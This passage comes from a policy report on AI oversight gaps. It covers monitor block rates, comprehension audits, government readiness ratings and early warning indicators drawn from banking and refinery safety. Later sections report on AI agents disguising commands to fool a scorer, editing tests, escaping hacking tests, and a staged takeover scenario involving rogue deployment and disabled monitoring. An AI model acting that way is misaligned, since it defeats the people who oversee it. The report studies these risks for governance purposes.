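| Permission lists | The actions AI may take with and without human approval | More actions with serious consequences need no approval |

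Chan and colleagues consider surveys, time records and permission lists the easiest starting points, and expect defect records to take the most effort. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outsiders could use public sources to estimate a few of the other measures, including the number of researchers at each company and how it uses its computing power.

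Some of these figures are hard to interpret on their own. According to IT之家, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions in August, or roughly 21,000. A fall in that number could mean that the agents had become safer or that the monitor had become worse at catching dangerous actions. Oversight red-teaming would help distinguish the two. If trials showed that the monitor caught 70 per cent of comparable dangerous actions, and every block was justified, about 9,000 other dangerous actions probably got through.

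Anthropic also checks agents' work afterwards. Its systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and send the roughly 50 with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000, to human reviewers. Reviewers could test how well the systems rank transcripts by also reading a random sample of the other flagged transcripts.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the measures published by Anthropic or OpenAI shows whether staff understand the work they approve. They propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor chooses a piece of research and questions the people responsible, who must answer without using AI. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process behind it, and be familiar with the main findings. They don't have to explain the model's internal workings, because the whole field understands those poorly. The warning sign is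 an important part of the work that no one on the team can explain.

The companies also have not said what reading of their measures would make them slow down or stop. Bodkin and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of automation metrics. They classify defect records as lagging indicators, since a fault has to surface before anyone can count it. A rise in minor defects could still warn a company before a major one, as damaged O-rings on earlier flights could have warned NASA before Challenger.

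### How well governments have prepared

The remaining proposal, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), rates 24 countries on 22 indicators grouped into six dimensions. It uses only public information, such as laws, official reports and membership lists, up to 31 August 2026. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the project's leaders include researchers from Beijing and Cambridge.

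| Dimension | What it covers | Countries with "relatively stable arrangements" |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Laws, regulators, resources and standards | About two-thirds for setting and updating standards |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Research, testing and control of deployment | About one-fifth for controlling deployment |
| Verification and compliance | Disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks | About one-quarter for reporting incidents and near misses |
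| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | Detection, warnings, emergency response and review | About two-thirds for monitoring, but 40% for responding to incidents |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | Responsibility for agents, open models and supply chains | About one-quarter for defining who is responsible |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | International cooperation, shared information and training | Over half for joining international bodies, but under 30% for cross-border warnings and exercises |

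Each indicator has a list of yes-or-no questions, and the answers place a country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. "Relatively stable arrangements" means tier S or A. To reach tier A on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of handling a specific AI incident since January 2024. If it has the channel and the duty but no such record, it gets a B. A country can reach even tier S without asking anyone to report near misses.

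A low tier is a bad sign. So is a high tier for monitoring combined with a low tier for response, because the government may notice a problem but have no prepared way to deal with it. The World Internet Conference does not combine the tiers into an overall score or ranking, so such contrasts stay visible.

A low tier may also mean only that a government publishes little, because the researchers answered "no" whenever they found no public evidence. Several indicators count tests and safety reports by domestic companies, so a country can score better simply because a large AI developer has its headquarters there. The ratings also don't measure how much AI a country uses. If use doubled while the government's arrangements stayed the same, its tiers would not change, but its oversight gap would probably have grown. This is the same problem as policy drift, and a government could detect it by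 comparing its tiers with deployment figures.

### Which parts of the gap have an indicator?

Several of these indicators, including ECAR, the CSI and the share of research that AI leads, measure how much oversight AI needs but not how much it gets. A rise in any of them is a reason to check whether oversight has kept up, using the indicators of legal reach, visibility, ability to judge and power to act in time.

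Visibility and ability to judge have the most indicators. Legal reach has no direct measure, because the readiness framework records whether a country has rules but not what share of the AI systems in use those rules cover. A country could pass a comprehensive law and score well even if the law didn't cover most internal deployment.

Existing indicators of overseers' power to act use the wrong timescale for the fastest incidents. Liu's measure of response time stops when an authority opens a formal review, which may be long before anyone changes or shuts down the system. OpenAI took only hours to respond to the alert on 19 July 2026, but that was still too late. A useful indicator would compare the time an overseer needs to stop a system with the time the system would take to cause serious harm.

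| Part of the gap | Indicators | What still lacks an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Readiness in institutions and in accountability | The share of AI systems in use that a binding rule covers |
| Visibility | Reporting latency, coverage, problems shared by several companies, subversion incidents, and readiness in verification, monitoring and international cooperation | The total number of deployments, without which coverage is a guess |
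| Ability to judge | CRTH, oversight red-teaming, researchers' time, defects in AI work, comprehension audits and readiness in technical safety | How accurately regulators and other outsiders judge a system |
| Power to act in time | Institutional response time, permission lists and readiness in incident response | The time needed to stop a system, compared with the time it needs to cause serious harm |
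| None: these measure the need for oversight | ECAR, ARS, the CSI, AI's share of research and code, and AI use in high-stakes decisions | |
| None: this measures help after harm | Distributional adjustment time | |

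## Do early warning indicators give warning in time?

Most indicators proposed for AI are too new to have been tested against real incidents. Banking and industrial safety offer better evidence, because people in both fields have relied on early warnings for decades and know what happened afterwards. Their experience suggests that an indicator can contain information about a danger and still fail as a warning.

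### What makes a warning useful

A warning has to come early enough for someone to respond, and how early depends on who has to act. An engineer may be able to stop a test within hours, whereas the EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act. Banks typically get 12 months to meet a new capital requirement. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, therefore wants its indicator to signal a crisis at least two to three years ahead.

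Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, add that a signal should be stable and easy to interpret. Officials hesitate to act on a signal that keeps switching on and off, and they tend to ignore one they don't understand. House prices are unreliable because they don't give a stable signal. They often rise quickly before a banking crisis but slow down in the final year, when it is hard to tell a healthy correction from the start of a crash.

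A useful indicator also has to raise few false alarms, which is difficult when the danger is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests of AI agents a year, and agents escape in ten of them. An alarm goes off in nine of those ten tests, but also in 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Only nine of the roughly 509 alarms each year would be real, so staff might well start to dismiss alarms.

Raising the alarm's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the company would also miss more escapes. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The company can tolerate many false alarms if each one pauses a single test for an hour, but if each one halts all training for a month, even a few may lead managers to switch the alarm off.

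### The credit-to-GDP gap

The credit-to-GDP gap, a model for Mehta's Capability Surge Index, is one of the most thoroughly tested early warning indicators in any field. If households and companies owe 150 per cent of GDP and the long-term trend is 140 per cent, the gap is 10 percentage points. A large gap suggests that lending has grown unusually fast, as it often does before a banking crisis.

In *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, Drehmann (2013) tested the gap on 39 economies and 33 crises, using data from no earlier than 1970. A crisis counted as predicted if the gap exceeded a given threshold at any time in the three years before it. The last column of the table shows the false-alarm rate, calculated by multiplying Drehmann's hit rate by his noise-to-signal ratio (the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate).

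| Threshold (percentage points) | Crises predicted | Noise-to-signal ratio | Quiet periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | 35% |
| 6 | 82% | 33% | 27% |
| 8 | 79% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 70% | 22% | 15% |

In a later test, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann's *Early warning indicators of banking crises* found that a threshold of 9 predicted 80 per cent of 30 crises and gave false alarms in about 21 per cent of quiet periods. The chance that a country above the threshold will have a crisis can be much lower than 80 per cent. If a country has one crisis every 25 years, 12 of the 100 quarters in that time fall within the three years before it. The other 88 would include about 18 false alarms. Even if the signal were on for 80 per cent of the 12 pre-crisis quarters, or about ten, there would be 28 signals in total and only ten would be correct.

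A country above the threshold would therefore have at most about a one in three chance of a crisis within three years, compared with 12 per cent in an average quarter. The true chance is probably lower, because a crisis counts as predicted if the country was above the threshold in even one quarter.

Some of the false alarms were still useful. Aldasoro and colleagues note that the gap often gives a signal five to seven years before a crisis, which counts as an error in their test. In the Netherlands, it signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, and the crisis came in 2008. A regulator who had made banks hold more capital in 1998 would have been right about the danger, but might have struggled to defend the decision in 2005, when the signal had stopped and there had been no crisis.

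False alarms are also fairly cheap in banking. According to Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, the median estimates suggest that raising capital requirements by one percentage point reduces GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Extra capital can also protect banks against losses unrelated to a credit boom. An indicator that is wrong two times in three may still be worth acting on when the response is this cheap, but it would be a poor reason to take expensive measures.

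### What critics say about the gap

The credit-to-GDP gap's record depends partly on how researchers calculate the trend. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best trend adapts to new data much faster than the standard one. Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine (2020), in *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises*, agree that credit gaps predict crises well, but note that the results involve many modelling choices, including how much weight to give false alarms.

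The choice of data also matters. The gap calculated from bank lending alone gave no sign of the United Kingdom's large credit boom before the 2007 crisis. When Drehmann included other lenders, which had driven much of the boom, the signal was clear. A measure of AI use that left out internal deployment could fail in the same way.

Thirty crises are also less evidence than they seem. Aldasoro and colleagues had only 19 crises when they compared several indicators on the same data, and 12 of these were part of the global financial crisis. Those 12 had related causes, so they were not independent tests. Most countries have two crises or fewer in the data, which makes it almost impossible to establish whether the gap works for any one country. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the gap had worked well in the United Kingdom but warned that this did not guarantee future success.

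As of June 2017, both the gap and a measure of debt repayments were above their danger thresholds in Canada, China and Hong Kong, but none of the three had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. The warnings would count as false alarms under the researchers' own rules, though serious trouble began in China's property market in 2021.

*Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), a paper from the International Monetary Fund, makes the most practical criticism, which is that the gap can stay negative for years after a lending boom ends because the high borrowing of the boom years keeps the trend high. Spain's gap was −50.7 points in June 2017. If the trend had stayed the same, borrowing could have grown by almost 60 per cent of GDP before the gap reached the danger threshold of 9.

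Many regulators felt unable to ask banks for more capital while the gap was deeply negative. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, 66 countries had rules for an extra capital reserve that banks could use in a crisis, but had set the requirement at zero. Only 17 countries had a reserve available. The pandemic did not start with a credit boom, so nobody could have expected the gap to predict it. Regulators were wrong to wait for this particular warning before building a general protection. Miettinen and Nier favour a standing reserve that banks build in normal times, which would give some protection even against shocks that no indicator predicts.

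### A simulation of AI agents in hospitals

AI has no comparable history of crises on which to test indicators. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) instead uses a computer simulation to examine two indicators. The orphan ratio is the share of an organisation's AI agents that run without an active owner or approval, for example because the responsible employee has left. The control drift rate is the share of agents that operate outside their approved policy, model, prompt or configuration.

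The researchers simulated three imaginary healthcare organisations over six months, running the simulation 1,000 times for each. Every month, each agent had a baseline chance of 5 per cent of losing its owner and 8 per cent of drifting from its approved task, with similar or smaller chances of five other failures. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each indicator and the incident rate one month later, assuming that nobody was managing the agents centrally. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive relationship and 0 means none.

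| Organisation | Beds | Agents at start | New agents a month, on average | Correlation with incidents a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: community hospital | 150 | 4 | 1 | 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Medium: regional system | 400 | 10 | 2 | 0.60 for orphan ratio, 0.59 for control drift |
| Large: academic medical centre | 800 | 22 | 3.5 | −0.47 to −0.48 |

The indicators gave some warning in the small and medium-sized organisations. In the large one, higher readings tended to come before fewer incidents per agent, so a manager who relied on them would have expected trouble at the wrong time. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is a ceiling effect, in which the incident rate levels off while the indicators keep rising. They conclude that in large organisations the indicators are better for describing current conditions than for predicting incidents, and that thresholds may need to vary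 with the number of agents.

The ceiling effect explains only part of the result. If the incident rate had simply levelled off, the correlation should have moved towards zero. Instead it was clearly negative, which means the rate tended to fall as the indicators rose, and the researchers do not explain why.

Their suggestion about thresholds is more convincing. If one of the small hospital's four agents loses its owner, the orphan ratio rises to 25 per cent. The researchers' scale puts anything above 20 per cent in its worst category, so a single resignation could trigger the most serious warning. The same event at the large organisation would raise the ratio by less than five percentage points.

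Even the correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence about real hospitals. The researchers had no data for estimating failure rates, so they chose the rates, and the results mainly reflect those choices. Each six-month run also gives only five pairs of one month's reading and the next month's incidents. If both rise as agents accumulate, they will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Losing an owner and drifting are also two of the seven failures the simulation generates. The paper leaves unclear whether these failures count as incidents. If they do, part of the correlation is built into the simulation.

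### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. One of BP's main measures of refinery safety had been improving before the explosion.

That measure was the rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had reduced these injuries significantly but had mistaken the improvement for evidence of process safety, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials under control, which depends on things like working instruments and well-maintained equipment. Better footwear and handrails can reduce falls, but they don't make a tower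 less likely to overflow.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that process safety at Texas City declined further in 2004. The tower involved in the explosion had overfilled before, and some of its instruments were faulty. Counts of tower overfills and faulty instruments would have been a much better leading indicator than the injury rate.

EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that BP's regulator, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. A refinery could therefore attract less attention by preventing minor injuries, even if the risk of an explosion was growing. BP and the regulator were not independent checks, because both relied on the same misleading measure.

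After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on the company's senior executives to use new indicators and improve incident reporting. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the board listed the development and tracking of safety performance indicators among the industry's advances. This shows that companies now collect better figures, but not that the figures have prevented explosions.

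AI companies could easily repeat BP's mistake. If a chatbot gives fewer offensive answers each month, users will notice the improvement, but the company can learn almost nothing from it about whether an unreleased model could escape from a hacking test.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

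Both hospital indicators would be easy to improve without making anyone safer. A manager could reduce the orphan ratio to zero in an afternoon by naming one IT employee as the owner of every abandoned agent, and could eliminate control drift by rewriting the approved settings to match what the agents were already doing. Rewriting the settings would also turn a departure from the rules into the new rule, much as NASA came to accept damaged O-rings.

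An indicator can also lose predictive power because regulators act on its warnings successfully. Suppose an indicator gives 30 warnings, and ten would be followed by banking crises if nobody responded. If regulators prevent six of those crises, only four of the 30 warnings come before a crisis, and the indicator looks less accurate. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis argue that such a decline in the credit gap's record should count as a success. They are right in principle, but a bad indicator would produce the same pattern. Researchers can tell a useful indicator from a bad one only if they know what regulators did after each warning and can estimate what would have happened otherwise.

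### When the overseen company supplies the data

A company that reports on its own safety can improve its figures by reporting less, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose workers have 50 near misses a month and report 40. A new manager starts blaming whoever files a report, and the number of reports falls to ten. This looks like a 75 per cent improvement, but the work is just as dangerous and the manager knows much less about it. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP lacked a reporting and learning culture at Texas City, so even a good set of indicators might have falsely reassured managers.

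Missing records can be as misleading as missing reports, because the agents most likely to lack an owner are also the least likely to be registered. If a hospital's register lists 100 AI agents, five of them without an owner, the orphan ratio is 5 per cent. If departments are also running 50 unregistered agents, none with an owner, the true ratio is 37 per cent.

The credit gap is less exposed to this problem. Statistical offices and central banks compile the figures for whole economies, so a single bank can't do much to change its country's credit gap. AI developers, by contrast, hold most of the data on their own internal work.

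### When nobody has to respond

BP's Texas City refinery had accurate warnings. A 2002 study warned of a major incident at the site, and a 2003 audit described the condition of its infrastructure and assets as poor. One of the key risks identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". The Chemical Safety Board judged BP's response to these reports ineffective, and the company made further budget cuts in 2005. Similarly, OpenAI's staff saw the signs in May and June 2026 but let the tests continue.

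One solution is to make the response automatic. The Basel rules deliberately do not do this, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis defend that decision. The credit gap can rise in a recession simply because GDP has fallen, and an automatic rule might then require banks to hold more capital just when they need to keep lending. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis want regulators to use the gap as a starting point for judgement and to explain their decisions publicly.

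But relying on judgement gives opponents a chance to delay. Miettinen and Nier point out that banks and politicians may resist a request for more capital, and that regulators have had to prove credit was excessive before they could act. By the time the proof is convincing, it may be too late to build a reserve.

A compromise would be to make only the first step automatic. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a named person would have to act by a fixed date or publish the reasons for not acting. This would allow for judgement, but nobody could ignore the warning without leaving a record. It would work best for dangers that develop over months. An AI agent that is already stealing passwords should be paused immediately and the decision explained afterwards.

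### How good is the evidence on AI governance measures?

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) reviewed 130 studies and graded the evidence for several ways of governing AI. These are mostly safeguards and rules rather than warning indicators, but the grades help show how often researchers have tested such measures against results.

| Measure | Grade for evidence |
|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | Weak |
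| Technical standards | Moderate, for process |
| Impact assessments before deployment | Moderate |
| Supervised trials with a regulator | Moderate |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Moderate, for single exchanges |
| Testing by simulated attack | Strong, for discovering faults |
| Automatic shutdown mechanisms | Strong, for process |

Strong evidence that simulated attacks find faults does not show that companies fix those faults or that fewer people are harmed. Amin and colleagues describe the field as "procedurally mature but scientifically immature" because most studies check whether an organisation followed a procedure, and few measure whether the procedure reduced harm. BP's injury figures illustrate how wide the gap between following a procedure and reducing harm can be.

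The review has serious weaknesses. According to its text, the database searches found 4,286 records, but its table of the same searches adds up to 589. In one place it lists 388 studies as excluded mainly because of the type of study, such as those without empirical testing, and in another it lists the same number as excluded for low quality scores. Its claim of a "near-zero correlation" between compliance paperwork and safety outcomes has no figure beside it.

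They also use the review to promote their own governance scheme, which gives them an interest in finding existing methods inadequate. Their general verdict is plausible and fits the lack of real-world data behind the hospital simulation. But the individual grades are too unreliable to guide a regulator's choice between measures.

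## Could slowly growing gaps end in catastrophe?

The failures described so far were limited in scale. The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people and Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands, but the affected societies could still investigate and change course. In an existential catastrophe, humanity would die out or permanently lose its potential to thrive. Some researchers argue that AI could cause such a catastrophe gradually, through smaller problems that nobody corrected, as well as suddenly, as people usually picture it. In the gradual case, a slowly growing oversight gap would be part of the cause.

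### Accumulative risk

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive and accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely powerful AI system causes an abrupt disaster. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from different systems weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The accumulative argument has four premises:

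1. Many AI systems cause local damage, such as fraud, false information or lost jobs.
2. The damage spreads to connected parts of society.
3. Different kinds of damage make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to recover, until a further shock causes permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have destroyed trust in public information. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

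Slowly growing gaps can end in catastrophe only if harm builds up faster than people repair it. Suppose AI adds five points of damage to a society each year, and the society repairs a fixed share of the damage left over from the year before. The society collapses if damage exceeds 100 points, and a shock will eventually add 60 points at once.

| Share repaired each year | Damage after 10 years | Damage after 20 years | Long-run level | Survives the shock in year 20? |
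|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 10% | 33 | 44 | 50 | No |
| 5% | 40 | 64 | 100 | No |

AI does the same amount of damage each year in every row. The long-run level of damage is the yearly damage divided by the share repaired, so halving the share repaired raises that level as much as doubling the yearly damage. A growing oversight gap could both reduce repair and increase yearly damage, since people cannot repair damage they have not noticed, and weaker checks let more of it through.

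Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes risks worse. People also resist, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. In the example, such resistance would raise the repair rate as damage becomes more obvious. Jedlička does not find this entirely reassuring, because conflict over AI could itself become a major disruption.

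The step from a severe crisis to a permanent one has the weakest support. Kasirzadeh accepts that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, but argues that the modern world is much more connected, as the rapid global spread of COVID-19 showed. But the same connected world produced vaccines within a year, so the pandemic is also evidence of recovery. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which signals would show that a society was approaching one.

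### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, the government would have less reason to listen to them.

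Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxes, so they can ignore their citizens more easily. The comparison is open to dispute. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally make countries less democratic. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive when a government comes to need its citizens less. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and a state that had automated both would be unprecedented.

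The argument also depends on competition. A company that kept strict human oversight would lose business to rivals that let AI decide, and a country that restricted AI would fall behind its neighbours. Trying to fix one problem could also worsen another. For example, if a government supported people who had lost their jobs, they would have an income but would depend on the government.

People could lose their influence to AI without anyone intending it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that each decision to hand work to AI could be reasonable, while together these decisions weakened the institutions people use to challenge decisions. It adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Jedlička doubts that the loss would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States govern AI so differently.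 Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition pushes all three in the same direction.

The economic figures they cite do not yet show the change they fear. Wages and other payments for labour had stayed at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending was around 70 per cent. A sustained fall in labour's share would be a warning, though people could still hold political power after losing economic power.

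Some early evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who sent feedback could explain the rise.

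Users rated these conversations higher than average, so a company that trained its models to please users might make the problem worse. But a person who lets an AI write their romantic messages has not lost influence over the government, and the study did not examine institutions.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because they combine two features. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways neither designers nor operators expected. Tight coupling means one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. A nuclear plant has both features, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since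 a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts the rest of the campus.

Perrow warned that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding parts that can interact. The builders of the Fermi reactor near Detroit had added a piece of metal for safety. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

AI agents seem to fit Perrow's description. OpenAI's agents used a software service in a way its designers had not intended, and they moved faster than staff could respond. But OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble beforehand. Engineers had also seen signs of trouble before Three Mile Island, Perrow's leading example, so that accident was less of a surprise than his theory suggests.

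The sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised the theory in 1999 for giving no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. After an accident, it is easy to describe the system as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also did not say how often accidents should occur, so even a long period without accidents would not prove him wrong.

A fairer test would rank systems by complexity before looking at their accident records. Frank Wolf did this for American refineries in a 2001 study and found that the more complex ones released hazardous substances more often. The finding supports the view that complexity is dangerous, but not the stronger claim that good management cannot prevent the accidents.

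Perrow's theory is also about accidents in general, most of which fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Its main contribution to the debate about AI is to explain where the final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario might come from.

### Repair, pace and resilience

One reply to all three arguments is that small failures prompt repairs before large ones occur. Commercial aviation became very safe partly because investigators studied crashes and near misses, and airlines and manufacturers acted on the findings. But people can also get used to warnings, as NASA did when it kept flying the space shuttle after finding damaged O-rings.

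*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that this has been the usual response to AI incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but the essay lists it among many would-be warnings that people ignored over nine months. "Ignored" may be too strong, since companies can improve their security without announcing it. Even so, the earlier incidents did not lead OpenAI to monitor its hacking tests before July 2026.

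A second reply is that AI's effects spread only as fast as organisations can change. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For instance, AI might design a drug in days, but clinical trials would still take years, which would give people time to notice problems.

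The delay is much shorter inside AI companies, as shown by how quickly the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude has risen, so slow adoption by hospitals and courts offers little protection against an accident at a developer. Kapoor and colleagues have evidence that AI research has bottlenecks too, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that advanced AI agents produced in their tests. But those agents could still cause harm by acting on networked computers, which requires no research skill.

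Kapoor and colleagues also want to make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb damage and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on making each model safe. A hospital that can still treat patients when its computers fail is protected whether the cause is an AI agent, a hacker or a power cut. In the numerical example above, resilience would raise both the share of damage repaired each year and the level of damage at which society collapses.

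But they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their argument therefore supports the view that people could prevent an accumulative catastrophe, though they concede that people have not yet done much of the work.

### Cotra's view of the Hugging Face attack

These replies depend on people seeing the failures they need to repair. Ajeya Cotra, the outside investigator who called the Hugging Face incident possibly the last major warning shot, doubts that they will. In August 2026, Cotra argued that future groups of agents could hide their actions better and that companies could cover up problems.

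Cotra considered the attack more than halfway to a full AI takeover when compared with publicly known cases from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. The next stage would be a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be able to do this within about six months, or by the end of February 2027.

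In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents would then tamper with the company's monitoring and bring newer models into their group. The company would hand them more and more of its work until they controlled it. By then governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems, which would let the agents seize power. The takeover would be abrupt, but it could happen only if oversight had been falling behind for some time.

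The scenario has about five steps: setting up the deployment, disabling monitoring, recruiting newer models, taking over the company and seizing wider power. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have a 3 per cent chance. With a 90 per cent chance at each step, it would have a 59 per cent chance. Early success might also make later steps easier, because agents that had disabled monitoring would face less resistance, so a long chain of events is not necessarily unlikely.

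The incident gives some support to the first two steps. Cotra reports that in about 7 per cent of the records investigators examined, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Most of these disguises were small trials aimed at fooling the automatic scorer. Cotra acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide from people or plan for the long term. The forecast is about what agents will be able to do, but the rest of the scenario also requires them to pursue hidden aims for months.

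### The outages of November 2026

A series of technology failures in November 2026 is a small test of how much large organisations depend on the same things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency, all between 11 and 17 November. The FAA's network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

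Microsoft's email, its Teams messaging service and its AI assistant Copilot clearly failed together. All three stopped working properly, and the company partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. Safeguards that look independent can fail from a common cause like this, and a business that planned to use Teams whenever its email failed would have lost both.

No similar evidence links the organisations. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. In a separate event the same month, a cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system.

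Five unrelated failures in a week are less remarkable than they seem. Suppose 100 prominent organisations each have a newsworthy outage once every two years, at random. The chance of five or more outages in any given week would be only 0.3 per cent, but the chance of at least one such week would be about 15 per cent over a year and about 55 per cent over five years.

The episode does not show an AI failure either. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. AI's role was indirect, in that AI tools are finding more software flaws, so organisations are hurrying to fix them before hackers exploit them. A hasty fix can break something else. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More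 Tech Outages*, expects the pattern to recur many times in the coming months.

The NSA's outage fits Perrow's warning that safety measures can cause failures of their own. It offers much less support for accumulative risk, because none of the outages set off a wider collapse. Tracing several outages to one patch or supplier would strengthen the case for a dangerous shared dependence. Longer recovery times after each new round of outages would be more worrying, because they would suggest organisations were losing their ability to repair the damage.

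### What evidence would change the argument?

Each argument depends on a premise that researchers could test at least partly.

| Argument | Premise that matters most | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | Harm builds up faster than society repairs it, and collapse would be permanent | Recovery from similar shocks takes longer as AI use grows | Recovery times stay the same or get shorter |
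| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions serve people mainly because they need their work | Citizens lose rights or services where governments come to need less human labour | Citizens keep their influence in such places |
| Normal accidents | Good management cannot prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems | Such systems have more accidents even when managed equally well | Differences in management explain most of the accidents |
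| Cotra's warning | Agents will try to stay hidden from their developers and will succeed | Agents evade monitoring for weeks in trials or in real use | Monitors reliably find hidden agents that testers have planted |
| Repair and resilience | Failures stay visible, and people act on them in time | Organisations fix the causes of near misses | Incidents keep recurring for the same reasons |

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes measures that would help with several of these, such as the share of software changes that AI tools start and how often people overrule them. A fall in how often people do so could be good or bad news, like a fall in the number of actions a monitor blocks. An organisation could find out which by planting a few known errors and seeing whether its staff catch them.

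Some of the evidence will arrive sooner than the rest. Testers could check Cotra's forecast about hidden agents in early 2027 by asking agents to set up a covert deployment in a closed copy of a company's systems. It could take decades to learn whether governments still listen to people whose work they no longer need. If governments have stopped listening by then, those people might find it hard to change that.

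## What narrows a gap, before or after an incident?

An incident can narrow an oversight gap quickly, because it makes a danger hard to deny and gives people with a ready proposal a chance to win support. But many incidents change little, and a country that relies on them has to suffer the harm first. Near-miss reports, emergency exercises and rules that tighten automatically can narrow the gap without a disaster, though each can fail in its own way.

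### When a disaster leads to new policy

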